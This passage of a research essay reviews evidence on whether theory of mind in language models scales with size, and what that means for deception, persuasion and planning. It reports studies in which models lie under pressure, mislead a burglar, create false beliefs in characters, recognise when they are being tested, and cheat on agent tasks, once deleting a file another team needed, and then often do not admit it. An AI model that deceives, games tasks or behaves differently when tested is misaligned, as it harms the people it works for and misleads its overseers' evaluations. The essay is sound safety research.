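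Another experiment suggests that models may instead be learning patterns in the stories. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on different orders of Hi-ToM. After training on orders 1 to 3, it did best at fourth order, which it had never seen, and worst at first order. They suspect that it exploited a pattern in the computer-generated stories but do not identify it.

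The pepper story suggests a likely shortcut. All 120 possible fourth-order questions that name four of the five people have the same answer, the blue bottle. Sophia left first, when the pepper was in the bottle. If a question leaves her out, it must name Jacob, who left next, while the pepper was still there. A model could ignore the names and always choose the place where the object was when the first person left. This shortcut would give the right answer to every fourth-order question about the story, but to only two of the five first-order questions.

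The shortcut's accuracy is easy to calculate for stories with one round and no lies, in which each person has a 50% chance of moving the object to a new place.

| Order | Shortcut (calculated) | Before training | Trained on order 4 only | Trained on orders 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 66% | 35% | 73% |
| 2 | 61% | 48% | 53% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 29% | 73% | 87% |
| 4 | 90% | 34% | 86% | 94% |

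The model trained only on fourth-order questions scores within 9 points of the shortcut at every order. Some of this match may be luck, because the real test also includes longer stories and lies, and the researchers did not check for the shortcut. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 must have learned more than the shortcut, since it scores much higher on first-order questions.

The training did not transfer well to new stories or question types. Sarangi and Salam trained the 7B model on seven combinations of tests and then tried each version on OpenToM, a set of longer stories that none of them had trained on. The scores ranged from 57% to 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Training on conversations from a test called FANToM raised accuracy from 27% to 91.5% on yes-or-no questions about what people believed. But when the trained model had to list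 the people who knew a fact, it scored 41%, slightly below the untrained model's 43%.

Sarangi and Salam add in the published version, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), that some gains on unfamiliar tests appeared unpredictably during training but did not carry over to other tests. They conclude that the models had probably overfitted to the training tests. Lu and colleagues found gains on ToMi, which they had not used in training, but this transfer is much easier because ToMi's stories are computer-generated and have plots similar to Hi-ToM's.

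### One size, many scores

A single model's scores on Hi-ToM vary so much that they are weak evidence of what a model of its size can do. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B with no extra training. It scored 28% when asked for only an answer and 43% when asked to state a short if-then rule first. Lu and colleagues got 52% from the same model with step-by-step reasoning. The studies used different selections of questions, which may explain some of the variation. Even so, changing the prompt gained Oh and colleagues 15 points, not far short of the 22-point gap between the 0.5B and 7B models in Lu and colleagues' tests.

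Examples in the prompt can help even more. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, raised the same 7B model's score from 41% to 61% by showing it up to four answered questions. These examples came from the same group of stories as the test question, so they may have contained clues to the answer. In the same study, GPT-oss-20B scored lower than two models less than half its size, with or without the examples.

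Models can also have the right information without using it. Saxena and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B stories and asked it to identify a character's mental state, then predict what the character would do. It was right about the mental state 99% of the time but about the behaviour only 29% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63%. A larger model might not have needed the reminder, but the smaller one evidently could make many of these predictions.

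Size still matters in some of these experiments. Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to write an if-then rule before answering. After this training, accuracy on new Hi-ToM questions increased with model size, from 16% at 0.5B to 68% at 14B, with a small dip at 3B. Lu and colleagues found almost no size trend after training. This is perhaps because they trained on 2,000 Hi-ToM-style questions, while Oh and colleagues' Hi-ToM training set had 720, and larger models may need fewer examples to learn how these questions work.

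The two studies by Oh and Saxena and their colleagues appeared in October 2026 but used models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current systems may do much better. To find out whether reasoning can make up for smaller size, researchers could test every model in a family such as Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using a token limit high enough for the models to finish. The questions would need to cover both true and false beliefs and vary who leaves when, so that no fixed rule gives the answer.

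## What the trends predict about planning, persuasion and deception

A model that says where Maxi will look for his chocolate doesn't affect what Maxi believes, but an AI agent that sends email or edits shared files affects what people see and therefore what they believe. To judge the risk of deception, researchers need to know whether models can plan actions that lead someone to a particular belief, and how often they would do so without being told to.

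### Where Olivia thinks the laptop is

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals about what characters should believe and let the models move people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can do this in three steps by moving Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to reception. If it swapped the last two steps, Olivia would see the laptop leave.

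The researchers placed 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for 600 tasks. Each goal combines up to three beliefs, some of them second-order. In 440 tasks at least one belief has to be false, and in the other 160 all are true. Forty people passed two simple practice tasks, then did 15 tasks each by dragging characters and objects across a screen.

The six models worked from text. They also took a question-answering version, in which they read a story where the goal had already been met and passed only if they answered every question about it correctly.

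| | Creating true beliefs | Creating false beliefs | Answering questions (false-belief tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |

(The true-belief percentages follow from the variances that Slater and colleagues report.)

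GPT-5 was the only model to beat the people at creating false beliefs. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than the people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two Haiku models succeeded once in 880 attempts.

The Haiku models did about as well as people at creating true beliefs, probably because a model can often create a true belief just by moving things in plain view, whereas creating a false one requires keeping someone away at the right moment. Sonnet 4.5 did far better than the Haiku models on false beliefs but clearly worse on true ones. OLMo 2 showed a similar trade-off as model size increased, although the tasks are too different to assume the same cause.

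The Haiku models in these results date from 2024 and the others from 2025, and none of the companies has disclosed parameter counts. The improvement could therefore come from size, data, post-training or longer reasoning.

Question-answering scores are a poor guide to how well models perform on action tasks. They separate the Haiku models from the rest, but the other four models score within 8 points of each other on questions and range from 34% to 80% on actions. GPT-5 has the lowest question score of the four and by far the highest action score. The two measures are also only loosely related on individual tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 failed the questions about a story, it failed the corresponding action task 69% of the time, compared with 52.5% overall. For GPT-5, the figures were 27% and 20%. Most of the evidence about model size comes from questions and sentence completions, so it may be of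 little use for predicting what larger models can do as agents.

Slater and colleagues see the extra difficulty of false beliefs as a good sign for safety, because it suggests that models are better at honest influence than at deception. They acknowledge, however, that the gap is only 8 points in GPT-5. They also report that models' success varied more between settings than people's did, but for false beliefs the variation is no greater than chance would produce with 88 tasks per setting.

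The test is easier than real deception in one important way. The characters go wherever the model sends them and never get suspicious.

### Pointing a burglar to the wrong room

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models, including several versions of GPT, on both reasoning about beliefs and deception. In one deception task, the prompt describes a house where the model wants to stop a burglar from stealing an expensive item, and only the model knows which room holds the item. When the burglar asks where the item is, the deceptive answer is the other room. In the matching false-belief task, the model has already pointed a visitor to the wrong room and must say where the visitor will look.

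The second-order version adds a friend's warning that the burglar expects a trick, so misleading him now requires naming the right room. The table shows averages across two kinds of task, one with rooms and one with labelled boxes.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order false belief | 91% | 98% |
| First-order deception | 94% | 99% |
| Second-order false belief | 90% | 97% |
| Second-order deception | 5% | 37% |
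| Second-order deception, reasoning step by step | 4% | 71% |

Both models predicted what a suspicious visitor would do but often failed to use that insight when choosing what to say to a suspicious burglar. ChatGPT almost always tried the simple trick that the burglar expected. This resembles the gap between answering and acting in the study by Slater and colleagues, but a model could answer the second-order belief question correctly just by naming the item's real location, since that is where the visitor will look.

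Across the ten models, first-order false-belief scores and first-order deception scores correlated at 0.61 for rooms and 0.67 for boxes. With ten models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.63 to be statistically significant, so these results only weakly support a link between the two abilities. The stronger models were also better at following instructions and keeping track of objects, which would raise both scores even if neither ability depended on the other.

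The role of size is also unclear. Keller and Eisenmann write that larger models, more training data or newer training methods could each explain the improvement in deception. Kosinski listed both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT at 175B parameters, yet Hagendorff describes only text-davinci-003 as performing at chance. That description needs care because it relies on an average of 63% deceptive answers across tasks. ChatGPT averages 49% over the four kinds of deception task because its successes on the first-order tasks offset its failures on the second-order ones.

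### Small gains in persuasion

The evidence about model size is better for persuasion, because researchers have compared many open-weight models under the same conditions. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) gave the same instruction tuning to 22 base models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote arguments of about 200 words on ten US political issues, as did GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The 25,982 participants each read one argument or none, then rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100.

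The effect of a message rose with the natural logarithm of the model's size:

change in agreement = a + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10). Accuracy on the 192 passages may follow a curve of the same general shape, with its own slope.

Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because their messages were more consistently readable, on topic and on the assigned side of the issue. When the researchers controlled for a score based on these three criteria, model size no longer had a significant effect. Features such as emotional language, moral language and length did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores, which suggests that making models larger would add little persuasiveness. The researchers caution that they could not assign these scores at random, so something else may explain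 the pattern.

A short message gives a model no chance to respond to its reader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) therefore studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The study measured scale by training computation instead of parameter count.

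| Evidence | Tenfold increase in | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | parameters | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.3) |
| Conversations, all models | computation | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Conversations, models with the same post-training | computation | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Conversations, models with developers' own post-training | computation | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) |

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, more than their curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

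Neither study measured theory of mind, but in some of the second study's conversations, the model received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Personalization of this and other kinds added only 0.43 points on average, though it should have helped a lot if persuasion depended mainly on understanding the other person's mind. The models may have picked up much of the same information during the conversation, so the result does not show that understanding the person is useless.

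Supplying information mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. But according to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-4o's statements were less accurate under the information prompt, at 62% compared with 78% under the other prompts. The model may have had no better information, so its inaccurate claims were not necessarily lies.

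### Lying under pressure

To separate lies from mistakes, researchers need to know what a model would say without a reason to mislead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models a prompt with a reason to misstate a fact, for example in a press statement. They then asked neutral questions about the same fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They treated consistent answers as the model's belief and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, even if the belief was wrong. An automatic judge compared the statement with the belief and agreed with human labels 86% of the time.

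Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) and to lie more often (correlation with honesty −0.60). The table shows how this happens within one family, the seven Qwen2.5 models. Its last column, calculated from the previous two, excludes cases where the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

| Qwen2.5 | Accuracy | Honest | Lies | Lies as a share of honest statements and lies |
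|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21% | 16% | 15% | 49% |
| 1.5B | 29% | 26% | 27% | 51% |
| 3B | 47% | 31% | 34% | 52% |
| 7B | 52% | 29% | 39% | 57% |
| 14B | 64% | 27% | 48% | 64% |
| 32B | 64% | 29% | 44% | 60% |
| 72B | 66% | 23% | 49% | 68% |

The share of lies more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, partly because the 0.5B model often has no consistent belief to contradict. Among clear statements, the share of lies rises only from about half to two thirds. The one-half figure is itself doubtful, because a model that answered yes-or-no questions at random under pressure would contradict itself about half the time. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, the correlation between computation and dishonesty weakened but did not disappear.

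Other model families do not follow the same curve. Llama 3.1 lied in 24% of cases at 8B, 44% at 70B and 28% at 405B. Llama 2 barely changed, from 22% at 7B to 27% at 70B. Rates also varied widely among large models from different companies, from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. This 36-point range is slightly larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

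MASK does not test theory of mind. A model can write a false press statement because the prompt rewards it, without reasoning much about what a particular reader believes. The results are therefore evidence about how lying relates to model size, but not about whether better reasoning about minds leads to more lies.

### Recognizing a test

A model that can tell when researchers are testing it might behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which would make measurements of honesty misleading. Some researchers have reported that this ability, known as evaluation awareness, grows predictably with model size.

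*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, tested whether probes on models from 0.27B to 70B parameters could distinguish prompts written as tests from prompts typical of real use. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They report that the distance from 0.5 grew with model size as a power law, and propose using the curve to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

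The evidence is too thin to predict planning, persuasion or deception from these trends. Only one of the four model families, Gemma 3, had more than two sizes, and its largest model did not fit the family's pattern. The researchers left out Qwen because they were concerned that it had trained on test material. In their appendix, Qwen's scores do not rise with size.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the experiment with more model sizes per family and found no sign that Qwen 2.5 had memorized the prompts. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test.

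| Model | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 51% |

Qwen's probe scores go up and down, and Gemma 2's fall on both measures. The highest probe score, 0.87, came from Llama 3.2 1B, which did no better than guessing when asked directly. The first study tested different model families, so the power law might still hold for them, but it clearly does not hold for open-weight models in general.

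As models grow, how they recognize tests may change more consistently than how well they recognize them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that, among six models from 1B to about 14B parameters, smaller ones rely on the format of the prompt, while larger ones more often use higher-order reasoning. This reasoning could involve thinking about why someone would write such a prompt, which is close to theory of mind, but none of these studies compares it with performance on false-belief tasks.

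*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records as tests or real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These commercial models' sizes are unknown, and the choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08. The study measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

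Planning, persuasion and deception may not develop together. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. Knecht and colleagues found that writing that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

### From better reasoning to more deception

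The worry that larger models will deceive people more because they understand minds better combines four claims:

1. Larger models do better on tests of reasoning about minds.
2. Better test scores carry over to planning what other people will believe.
3. Models that can plan this are more able to deceive and manipulate.
4. Models that are more able to deceive do so more often.

The first claim is true on average for open-weight models, but the gains are moderate, depend on training and sometimes come with worse performance on true-belief questions. All-or-nothing scoring can also make the gains look more sudden than they are.

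The second has mixed support. No model with very low question scores did well at creating false beliefs, so some ability to answer the questions may be needed. But that ability is not enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest question score of the six models and failed two thirds of the tasks that required creating a false belief.

For deception, the third claim is almost true by definition. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, so a model that can plan to do this has much of what it needs. For persuasion, by contrast, much of the benefit of size came from writing coherent arguments, and knowing more about the person being persuaded added little. If models track beliefs with general-purpose mechanisms, a rise in deception could also reflect better general reasoning, with no special role for theory of mind.

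The fourth claim is the weakest. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that Hagendorff's prompts supplied the goal, such as protecting the expensive item, and described everything the burglar knew. The models showed that they could pick an action to suit a goal they were given, which is not evidence that they would adopt such a goal themselves. Hagendorff agrees that his study cannot show how inclined models are to deceive, and Slater and colleagues write the same about theirs.

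The argument does not need the fourth claim if a person who wants to deceive others gives the model that goal, because then only the model's ability matters. For this kind of misuse, a model that can create false beliefs 80% of the time is more dangerous than one that almost never can, whatever it does by default. The evidence on planning is more worrying for such misuse than the evidence on persuasion, where the gains from scale are small and a cheap model with special training can match a much larger one.

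### How often models do what they can

How often a model deceives people depends on how often it tries (its propensity) and how often its attempts succeed (its ability). Suppose an older model tries to deceive in 10% of conversations and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, so it deceives someone in 4% of conversations. If a newer model succeeds in 80% of its attempts but tries in only 1% of conversations, the rate falls to 0.8%, although a forecast based on ability alone would have predicted a rise.

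A model's propensity to deceive can change without any change in its size. In another experiment, Hagendorff removed the burglar and the stated wish to protect the item, and GPT-4 misled the visitor about the rooms in 0.4% of cases. When he added instructions to think of other people as rivals and consider unethical strategies, this rose to 60% with the same weights. In MASK, an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12 points. Without that instruction, the 70B version scored 5 points lower than the 7B version.

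Recent tests show how much strong models differ in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table adds figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

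| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the rates of two Google models differ by 55 points. Some capable models do not cheat often. The table cannot show whether cheating changes with model size, because the developers have not disclosed these models' sizes.

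The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from cybersecurity tests. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to break the rules, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI attributes much of the variation to training methods. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each, but differences that small could be due to chance.

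Cheating is only a rough stand-in for deception. An agent can delete a file or look up an answer without considering what anyone believes, and AISI uses the term "cheating" without assuming an intent to deceive. Concealing the cheating afterwards would be closer to deception. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time, though in some cases they may have misunderstood the rules.

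AISI points out that cheating by more capable models could have worse consequences even if the rate stays the same, because these models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Low rates in tests would also be less reassuring if models behaved better when they recognized a test.

### Useful influence on beliefs

Planning what someone will believe also has ordinary uses. Slater and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shows a user current flight data so that the user realizes a friend's plane will probably be late. They also expect the ability to help in teaching, where a tutor has to work out what a student has misunderstood. Winnie Street, one of Slater's co-authors, who also led the study comparing models with adults on nested beliefs, discussed both opportunities and risks in a 2024 paper, *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*.

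Weak theory of mind also causes problems. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-4 usually failed to acknowledge that a user held a false belief the user had just stated. A model that makes this error will struggle to correct the misunderstanding, and may accidentally mislead people because it misjudges what they already know.

Some uses that involve a false belief are not clearly harmful. In another example from Slater and colleagues, a company's agent checks documents before release so that journalists do not learn about an unannounced product. The journalists continue to believe that no such product exists. Many companies would consider this normal confidentiality, but it requires the same planning as hiding evidence of wrongdoing.
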